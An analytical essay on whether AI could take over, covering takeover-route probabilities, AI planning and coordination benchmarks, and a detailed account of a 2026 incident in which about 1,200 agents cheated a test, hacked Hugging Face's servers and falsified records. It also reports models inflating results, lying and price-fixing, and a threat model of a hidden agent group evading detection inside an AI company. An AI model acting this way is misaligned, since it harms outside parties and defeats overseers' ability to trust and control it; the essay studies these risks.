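If Cotra is right and an AI in command of an automated army turns it against the government, no soldier would have to help. But people would already have bought the machines, dismissed the crews and put the AI in command. If the AI had aims of its own by then and hid them, it would have got its most valuable help by deceiving these people.

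The case is slightly different if a state automates its army and some other AI later breaks into the command system. The generals who chose automation were not helping that AI, but it could win only because people had already removed the soldiers who might have refused to fight for it. Neither case shows that better planning and coordination would let an AI defeat armed forces like today's, whose weapons need human crews.

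Soldiers can refuse to take part in a coup when they receive the order, but to prevent a takeover by an automated army, legislators have to refuse years earlier, when they are deciding whether to buy the drones and the AI appears to be working well. They may not think of the purchase as helping an AI.

### Do the odds multiply or add?

Steckler's argument from compounding unlikelihood rests on the same arithmetic as calculating a long plan's chance of success. A route to power with five independent requirements, each with a 55 per cent chance of being met, has only about a 5 per cent chance of working.

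An AI needs only one route, however. If there are *n* independent routes and each has probability *p* of working, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If Steckler's three routes each have an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 14 per cent. With ten such routes, it is about 40 per cent. So a takeover by some route may not be improbable, even if each route is. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* notes that the classic arguments about AI risk assume an AI strong enough to take over very easily "via a wide variety of paths".

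The 40 per cent figure is too high if the routes can fail for the same reason. All of Steckler's routes need an AI that wants power and developers who miss this or fail to stop it in time. Several also require moving a lot of material, as Kaveh points out. The table below keeps each of ten routes at a 5 per cent chance of success, while placing progressively more of the difficulty in a single requirement that they share.

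| Chance that the shared requirement is met | Chance of each route working if it is | Chance that at least one of ten works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 40% |
| 50% | 10% | 33% |
| 20% | 25% | 19% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% |

The ten routes in the last row are effectively one, because whatever blocks the first blocks them all. The formula also assumes that an AI could try every route. If the first failed attempt led people to shut the AI down, the other nine routes would not help it unless it could tell beforehand which one would work.

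But shared causes also weaken Steckler's argument, because the requirements within a route are not independent either. An AI capable enough to overcome one barrier is more likely to overcome the next, and a major war would lower many barriers at once. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of such a war, and that five barriers stand between an AI and command of an army. Each has a 90 per cent chance of falling in wartime and a 20 per cent chance otherwise, or 34 per cent overall. If the barriers were independent, the chance that all five fall would be about 0.5 per cent. Because the war affects them all, the chance is about 12 per cent.

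These numbers are invented, and barriers that a war would not remove would lower the result. If two technical or industrial problems also had to be solved, each with an even chance of being solved whether or not there was a war, the 12 per cent would fall to 3 per cent. That is still about 25 times the 0.1 per cent from treating all seven as independent.

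## How well AI systems plan and strategise today

Barak and Edelman expected AI to gain most at work whose results can be judged quickly, and least at long-range strategy. By the end of 2026, researchers had tested AI systems on software projects lasting days, open research questions, forecasts of world events, small businesses and simulated nuclear crises. The results support the first expectation but are much weaker evidence about long-range strategy, because these tests did not set an AI against capable, adapting opponents for months.

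### The length of task an AI can finish

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's "50 per cent time horizon" is the human time at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they finish.

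By early 2026 the best models could do most of the tasks in the set, and METR considered any task-length estimate above 16 hours unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives results from a new set with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, that length would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months.

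A 50 per cent chance of success is of little use to someone planning a takeover. In 2025 Toby Ord suggested a simple model in which an agent has the same risk of failing in each hour of a task, measured in human working time. If the agent has a horizon of *h* hours, meaning that it finishes tasks of that length half the time, its chance of finishing a task of *t* hours is 2^(−*t*/*h*). An agent with a 40-hour horizon would finish 13-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time and month-long tasks (160 hours) 6 per cent of the time. Its chance of completing six months of work (about 1,000 hours) would be about one in 34 million.

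Real failures are less random than Ord's model assumes. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a long plan won't help an agent that fails at a necessary step every time. But an agent that knew its own weaknesses could choose a plan that avoids such steps, and might then do far better than Ord's model implies.

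The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their current level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A tenfold increase in the horizon is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

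Cheating causes a larger problem. METR (2026) put the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it tested in June, at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The lower figure better reflects how much work the model can do without cheating. Cheating may still be relevant to whether an AI could gain power, since strategy can involve getting round rules. But the model got round an automatic test that could not notice or respond, which is much easier than getting round a security team.

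### Work that nobody can check quickly

METR's November tests also included tasks that require judgment, which developers find harder to train than mathematics or programming. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

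Epoch AI tests models on its own employees' work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades them by the standards it applies to staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models the next month, including the two newest, and none met the standard for an employee.

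Companies' internal figures are also lower than METR's would suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well agents do the company's own research work. The agents complete 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They succeed at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but fail at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Programmers can usually test whether such code works, so ease of checking cannot be the only thing that affects how well agents do.

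Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that METR-style horizons at 80 per cent reliability were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks, so they are not METR's own measurements. Some of the gap also arises because METR times people who are new to the task, while a company's researchers know their own code. METR found in 2025 that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its regular programmers to fix the same problems. That could explain much of a 33-fold gap, but not why the gap is growing. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

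### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's October study tested whether AI could carry out a whole research project. As Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the researchers chose a recent paper that two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen. The paper introduced a way of training an AI on its own earlier mistakes. Each model had to invent a new training method that improved on the same starting point the paper used, with 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and no internet access.

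On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. It made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 per cent after the researchers allowed for this. The gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models overstated what they had done. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, so that a useless method would sometimes look better by luck. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A model that believed its own inflated reports would not know when to change its plan. These transcripts suggest that the models had a fairly accurate idea of how badly things were going, although Owen and Bye could not tell whether the behaviour came from deliberate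 cheating, confusion or incoherence.

Newer models were probably trained on the paper, but they still fell short of its result. GPT-6 Astra did best, apparently by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but gave up after several bad experiments. So even with the right idea, the models had trouble carrying it out and persisting with it.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes two similar cases. In each, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Three projects are too few for precise conclusions, and the models in both studies are already out of date. In both studies, though, the agents went wrong mostly in their research judgment rather than their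 programming.

### Why mathematical proof is a favourable case

These failures may seem surprising given AI's recent results in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, which a large team of agents had found in under four days. In November mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Finding such long proofs takes planning, so one might expect AI to cope with a modest research project.

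The difference lies in the feedback. Suppose a proof needs 100 intermediate results, and an AI has only a 5 per cent chance of proving each one per attempt. If a program checks its proofs, the AI can retry each result until it succeeds, and will finish after about 2,000 attempts. If it had no checker and had to get all 100 right the first time, its chance of success would be about 1 in 10^130. A correct step also stays correct, because the problem does not change while the AI works on it. A failed attempt uses only computing time and alerts nobody.

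Epoch AI's task was also scored automatically, but each measurement took hours of computing, and chance variation could hide a small improvement or look like one. Automatic grading was therefore not enough to make the task easy. By contrast, feedback in mathematics is exact and takes little computing. Feedback on a plan to take power would be worse than in either case, because a failed step might expose the AI and a successful one might later be undone.

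The availability of a checker is not reason enough to dismiss AI's mathematical results entirely. A checker can verify whether a step is right but cannot identify which steps are worth trying, a choice mathematicians have long regarded as a matter of taste and experience. AI has either acquired some of this judgment or replaced it with enough searching. Some parts of a larger plan, such as designing a component in a reliable simulation, may resemble mathematics, and AI's advantage in those parts could be very large. Yudkowsky's scenario consists mostly of such parts, unlike a plan that depends on what generals and voters will do.

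### Forecasting

Forecasting is closer to what a political or military planner has to do. On ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people and AIs give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. According to Epoch AI, the questions come from prediction markets and from databases of things like armed conflicts and share prices.

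Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, were still ahead of the best AI by 0.017 on the Brier score. The institute calculates this score as the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. A gap of 0.017 is the expected difference between a forecaster who always gives the true probability and one who is always 13 percentage points off.

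By July the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had more or less closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The results are more consistent with equal accuracy than with an AI lead. If Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41 per cent of the time.

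Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but the objection is fair. The latest models and the original superforecasters had answered none of the same questions, so the institute had to adjust the scores for difficulty. It planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

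The market questions also come with the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had done worse than the price they were given. None clearly beat it after a correction for the number of forecasters. A program that copied the price would therefore have matched or beaten nearly all of them. In comparisons with AI, the best professional forecasters still do slightly better. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated from past trends that the best AIs would score about 31 in July 2026, against 36 for the top professionals, and would catch up in about six months. Some people in the field thought AI was already better than this estimate suggested.

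AI now forecasts about as well as the best human forecasters, or soon will. This weakens the idea that political judgment is beyond machines, but AI has not yet shown the much longer foresight it would need to out-plan humanity. Forecasters also predict events they don't influence, whereas a planner needs to predict how opponents would respond to each of several possible moves. Only one of those moves will be made, so nobody can score the predictions about the others. And good forecasting is only a small part of power. Superforecasters have predicted events better than intelligence analysts and pundits for more than a decade, but this has not put any of them in power.

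### Running a business

Running a business takes many connected decisions, and an early mistake can ruin later results. In Vending-Bench 2 (2025), the AI-testing company Andon Labs has models run a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, the best result up to then. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000. Newer models have very likely improved on this, but the result shows that a model can keep a business going for a simulated year while missing most of the available profit.

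Opus 4.6 did well partly by lying and colluding. It told customers it had refunded them when it hadn't, and lied to suppliers to get lower prices. In a version with several competing machines, it got the other agents to join a price-fixing agreement. These simple tricks worked on simulated people who could not warn one another or stop trading with the model.

Real people are harder to manage. In spring 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the model into giving discounts and stocking metal cubes, which it sold at a loss. A later version with newer models and better tools mostly stopped losing money, but people could still talk it into bad deals. An AI that tried to gain power through people would have to deal with many who tried to exploit it.

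### Games with hidden information and negotiation

AI has beaten strong human players in some games where they hide information, bluff and adapt. Pluribus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. The game Diplomacy is closer to politics, because seven players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and nobody can get far without allies. In 2022 Meta's Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy against people, scored more than twice the average and finished in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game.

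These programs show that AI can in principle handle hidden information and negotiation. But each trained for a single game with fixed rules and could practise against itself as often as its developers liked, which is impossible in politics. Cicero succeeded by persuading people to cooperate with it, so it is poor evidence that a skilled strategist could succeed without human cooperation.

### Simulated crises

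General-purpose language models can play the part of a government without special training. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers against one another in 21 games. On each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The models bluffed without being told to, reasoned about what their opponents believed, and judged how well they could predict those opponents.

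The models were also very aggressive. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply, and no model ever chose to give way, though some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated much more readily when there was a deadline, so testing it only in open-ended games would have given a very misleading picture of its behaviour.

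The models' reasoning was sophisticated, but this doesn't show they were good strategists. They played against one another, so the games can't show how they would do against experienced officials. A willingness to escalate may help a model win a game that ends after a few dozen turns, but it would be disastrous for anyone who had to live in the world afterwards. In the Cuban missile crisis both governments made concessions, an option Payne's models never took.

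Michael Mazarr expects AI to change strategy mainly by making it faster. His book chapter *AI as Strategist* (2026), listed by RAND, describes crisis exercises in which Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini reacted to one another's moves. The exercises suggested a future in which AI agents advising governments make dozens of moves a day, constantly probing for an advantage, and even models that recognise the risk of escalation end up escalating. Leaders might be afraid to step in because they could not keep up. Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal because it comes from a small number of scenarios. If he is right, an AI could gain an advantage over human opponents without planning further ahead than they do, but only after governments had let AI make the moves.

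### What would count as superhuman strategy

No experiment could establish that an AI had Bostrom's strategising superpower, because the opponent would have to be the rest of civilisation. Researchers could test the weaker claim that an AI regularly beats the best human teams in contests that last for months. Players would need to be free to hide information, form alliances and find moves the organisers had not thought of. Both sides would need the same money and staff, because otherwise one might win only by being richer. The human teams should also have AI tools that do short tasks for them, since Barak and Edelman's argument is about people with such tools.

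Such a test may need fewer contests than expected. Researchers would need around 200 contests to detect an AI that wins 60 per cent of the time against equally matched teams, which would be very expensive if each contest took six months. They would probably need only about a dozen to detect an AI that wins 90 per cent of the time. An advantage large enough to overcome humanity's huge lead in weapons and factories should produce a win rate closer to 90 per cent.

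Researchers could learn more by varying the length of the contests. Barak and Edelman's view implies that an AI's advantage over people with AI tools should shrink as contests get longer. METR ran a similar comparison in 2024, though on machine-learning tasks and without opponents. The AI agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. If an AI's lead over human teams instead grew as contests lengthened from a day to a week to six months, that would be strong evidence against Barak and Edelman. A poor result for the AI would be harder to interpret, because a misaligned AI that was good at long-range strategy would have a reason to lose on purpose.

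## How well AI systems coordinate without human direction

Karnofsky's argument depends on large numbers of AIs being able to work together. AI companies tried this in 2026 with teams of a thousand or more. That July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart formed their own team.

### Teams that people set up

The largest of the official teams solved the Navier–Stokes problem. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked at the same time and reached the proof 88 hours after the first one started. They sent one another 2.7 million messages, or about three per agent per hour if all worked throughout.

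The agents found the Navier–Stokes proof, but OpenAI's staff made decisions that shaped the search. They asked some groups of agents to prove a statement and others to disprove it. They also set easier problems, and nearly 100 agents solved one of these, about a fluid without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. Staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the big problems, moved agents to it from the others and gave them the solution to the easier problem to build on. They switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model when one became available, and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and share them with the others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

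The agents organised themselves within each group, while people directed the groups. The people made few decisions, but they made the strategic ones, such as which problem to pursue and when to move all the agents to it. Nobody ran the same search without them, so there is no way to tell how much they contributed. Scientific American reports that the proof's method resembles one used by two mathematicians outside OpenAI, but the company denies that their work influenced the proof.

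A team this large can waste a lot of effort and still succeed if someone pays for the computing. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes work alone would cost about $6.5 million. Agents acting without their developers' approval would need another source for that much computing.

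Anthropic has run two large teams of AI agents on Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995. Their task was to write a proof that a computer can check line by line. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the first run, in which dozens of agents finished in 11 days. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what the others were doing and stopped working together. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that records how each statement breaks down into smaller ones and shows which are ready to prove. People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but Anthropic states that they wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

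For the second run, Anthropic removed both the platform and the researcher. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes how 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, using a third as many tokens. People still supplied a good deal beforehand:

- a list of 60 statements, made up of the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it;
- a one-sentence outline of the route, the necessary definitions and 47 smaller results from the first run;
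- a shared database, in which the agents claimed tasks, exchanged notes and recorded finished work;
- a hierarchy of one lead agent and 999 helpers.

During the run, the only prompting came from a program that sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time left. This is good evidence that agents can organise a large job once they have a leader and a plan. It is much weaker evidence that they could make the plan themselves, since the list of 59 intermediate steps they were given already contained most of it.

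Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The agents worked without active human intervention, and the project cost $20,000.

In each of these projects a computer could test the result, so no agent had to trust another's work. Agents in a conflict with people would have to rely on reports that no program could check, some of which might come from their opponents.

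### When extra agents help

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents with a shared forum looked for flaws in 15 open-source software projects, while other agents each searched an assigned section alone. The team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens and the lone agents found 21 using 6.5 million, so the team found about three times as many per token. But roughly half of the team's discoveries were outside the lone agents' assigned sections. Without those, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. The team seems to have gained mainly from being free to choose where to search, and its members also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

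Searching for flaws suits a team because an agent that misses one doesn't spoil the others' work. Anthropic also gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build an online fantasy game, whose parts depend on one another. All the games were bad, and neither assigning roles nor appointing a chief executive made much difference. With older models, the share of work that made it into the game fell steeply as the team grew. A team of 80 agents running Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes and merged few of them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided this problem by not editing one another's files. Only agents running Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, both shared files and merged most of their work.

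Kim and colleagues found a similar contrast in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). On financial analysis, which splits easily into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator did about 80 per cent better than a single agent. On tasks whose steps had to be done in order, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. Amdahl's law only limits the gain from extra agents, but these teams did worse than a single agent because they used part of a fixed budget to communicate.

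### How teams of AIs go wrong

The Cooperative AI Foundation's report on multi-agent risks distinguishes three kinds of failure. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite shared goals, conflict is a failure to cooperate because goals differ, and collusion is cooperation that people don't want. AIs trying to take power would need to collude well without too much miscoordination or conflict.

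Many coordination failures among AI agents resemble those in human workplaces. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) identifies 14 ways in which teams of agents fail, including repeating finished steps, withholding information and stopping before anyone has checked the result. But copies of one model also duplicate work because they tend to have the same idea. When 30 of Anthropic's agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 created a branch of the project with the same name. In another experiment, agents could talk to one another and were free to build anything impressive. More than half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

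Failed coordination can have worse results than wasted work. Agents sharing a limited system for running jobs all tried to get in first by sending constant requests. In one run they sent 2.4 million, of which the system accepted 117. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same time, so being alike was evidently not enough to make them cooperate.

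Agents also pass on errors. Anthropic had an agent make decisions based on reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have worked out which source to ignore. As that source lied more often, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62 per cent, while that of the newer Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent.

Too much trust in the majority causes a different error. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also held private facts that pointed to the right one. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly almost every time. With most models, groups chose correctly only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85 per cent of the time.

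A larger group of copies does not necessarily correct such mistakes. Suppose *n* agents each estimate a plan's chance of success and the group takes the average. If their errors are independent, most of them cancel out. If the correlation between any two agents' errors is *ρ*, the average is only as accurate as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent agents.

| Correlation between errors | 10 agents are worth | 1,000 agents are worth |
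|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Even with a modest correlation of 0.1 between their errors, a thousand copies together judge about as well as ten independent advisers. They can still do the work of a thousand agents, so a team of copies is likely to be much better at carrying out a plan than at noticing that it is wrong.

Some of these weaknesses are fading as models improve. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, without knowing about the others. They sabotaged one another, and with the older models most of these fights ended by force or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the fights ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out.

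Collusion came more easily to agents selling the same product. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they matched one another's public prices exactly. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise found that agents fairly often behaved in ways resembling collusion without being told to, and that safeguards on individual agents could not prevent it.

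### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a team of AI agents formed at OpenAI without anyone setting it up. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company reconstructing what happened. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

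OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The designers estimated that agents could not beat 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs in the intended way. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a software service they all used. On the evening of 8 July, one agent left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

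OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board of this kind on 6 July while dealing with a security problem. The next batch of agents started work on the evening of 7 July, and some of them were communicating again within a day.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an AI judge would read the record of their work and disqualify any answer they had found in the wrong way. They spent days looking for ways to fool this judge. OpenAI had not set one up, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had.

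About ten hours after the first message, an agent joined that had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget left. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over the work. The new agent, which METR calls PHASEONE[big], decided to delegate. It sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big].

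The agents also developed rules for sharing tools without interfering with one another, based on the words HOLD, VETO, STOP and "owner". The rules did not always work, and some disagreements turned into open conflict.

Some experiments could ruin the task of whichever agent ran them. PHASEONE[big] often appointed a recruiter, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One recruiter told an agent that it had already lost its chance of a score, but that the result could save hundreds of others. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs, but the group learned things that no agent could have found out alone. Volunteers often had little to lose because they already expected to be disqualified.

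The agents also targeted a company outside OpenAI, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They hoped that records stored there would show how the judge worked. On 11 July one agent found a way to read files on the company's servers. After a second agent confirmed it, hundreds stopped their other work to join in. About 700 agents took part in total, including over 90 per cent of the 533 already active on the board. Several became coordinators and assigned others to separate "lanes". The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought that helping the board's research was worthwhile.

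Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR suspects that an outside process stopped them but does not know why. Activity had already fallen sharply by the next day, when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. METR later found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the agents' records. All of these entries were small tests, and the agents' reasoning indicated that they wanted to mislead an imaginary judge rather than people.

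### How good the coordination was

These agents created a hierarchy, handed off projects when an agent's run was ending and moved hundreds of workers to a new project within hours. No one had given them a leader, a shared database or a list of milestones. METR thinks that a single agent of the same ability probably could not have reached some of the results, even if it ran for a very long time. The incident is therefore better evidence of self-organisation than either of the mathematics projects.

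It is also an example of a shared mistake. About 95 per cent of the agents ran the same model, and they accepted the same wrong conclusion about the judge. PHASEONE[big] then took this conclusion from the founder's notes and organised its largest projects around it. By 13 July the agents had still found no general way past the judge they imagined. A single agent that simply submitted its answer would have done better than the group.

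Cooperation was also unusually easy here because the agents had nothing to divide. A trick that fooled the judge would have helped every agent with an impossible task, so the agents avoided the problem of trust that AIs sharing out power would face. Anderson adds in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The 1,200 were a small, self-selected part of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, which may explain why, as far as Anderson knew, none of them tried to report or stop the group.

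Training may also have contributed. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under the direction of other agents made them more willing to defer. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute found copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 using public code repositories to coordinate across tests that were meant to be separate.

How readily bad behaviour spreads seems to depend on what the agents see. *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) discusses a Harvard preprint in which 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted. Mawer then planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. No agent copied the cheat, and none removed it. The agents at OpenAI had much stronger encouragement than a line of old code, because hundreds of other agents were reporting progress and asking for help.

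The investigators had six days to study over a thousand very long records, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. METR warns that these agents made errors and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

### Was it halfway to a takeover?

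After the investigation, Cotra wrote that, in her personal view, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover compared with the cheating known six months earlier, which typically involved a single agent altering a test or looking at answers it wasn't supposed to see. At OpenAI, over a thousand agents pursued projects that outlasted individual members. She thought one more jump of this kind in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company. In August 2026, she expected leading agents to be capable of this within about six months.

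In her account, the hidden group would bring in newer, more capable models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group could gain control of the company and the development of its future models. If governments and armed forces depended on those models by then, the group could seize power by force.

It is hard to say what "halfway" means without a defined endpoint. Progress so far has been in how agents behave towards one another, but much of what remains is of a different kind, since better coordination wouldn't by itself give agents weapons, factories or power stations. In Cotra's route, people hand over control, so it depends on human cooperation at nearly every stage. Staff would keep supplying computers, training better models and delegating work without knowing whom they were helping. Even if her argument is entirely right, it doesn't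 support the idea that AIs could win without people.

Circumstances may also explain much of the jump. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, gave some budgets large enough to run for days, and set many impossible tasks. Anderson notes that the company had also switched off its monitoring for these tests. Single agents a few months earlier had no such opportunity, so the comparison doesn't show how much the agents themselves had changed, and the next six months may not bring an equal jump. But companies are running larger teams of agents for longer, so such opportunities are likely to become more common.

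The agents also faced little opposition. They were trying to get a better test score, and for most of the week nobody was trying to stop them. They ran on OpenAI's computers, and the attack faded once its coordinators stopped running. They were also conspicuous. On 4 July, an earlier set of agents had used the shared service so heavily that it caused an outage, which led OpenAI to investigate. Yet according to Anderson, OpenAI cleared the old message board without detecting it. The agents had made little effort to hide from people, and Cotra thinks they could easily have been stealthier if people had been the ones they were trying to fool. OpenAI has also reported that agents broke into more of its own systems between 13 and 19 July, a period that METR did not examine.

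Hiding from people would have made it harder for the agents to coordinate. The board grew quickly because any agent that came across it could read everything and start posting, but OpenAI's staff could have planted an agent just as easily. To keep its plan secret from people looking for it, the group would have had to send fewer messages, vet newcomers and tell most members only part of it. Those precautions would have slowed the recruiting and sharing that made the group effective, and with fewer agents seeing each decision, mistakes would have been harder to catch.

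## Whether AI could keep itself running without human labour

The 1,200 agents that organised themselves at OpenAI ran on computers that people powered, cooled and repaired. More coordination would not have removed their dependence on that labour. To outlast humanity, AI systems would need machines to do this work and all the mining and manufacturing it depends on.

### What self-sufficiency requires

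In January 2026 Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a clearer thing to forecast than "artificial general intelligence", which people define in many ways. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

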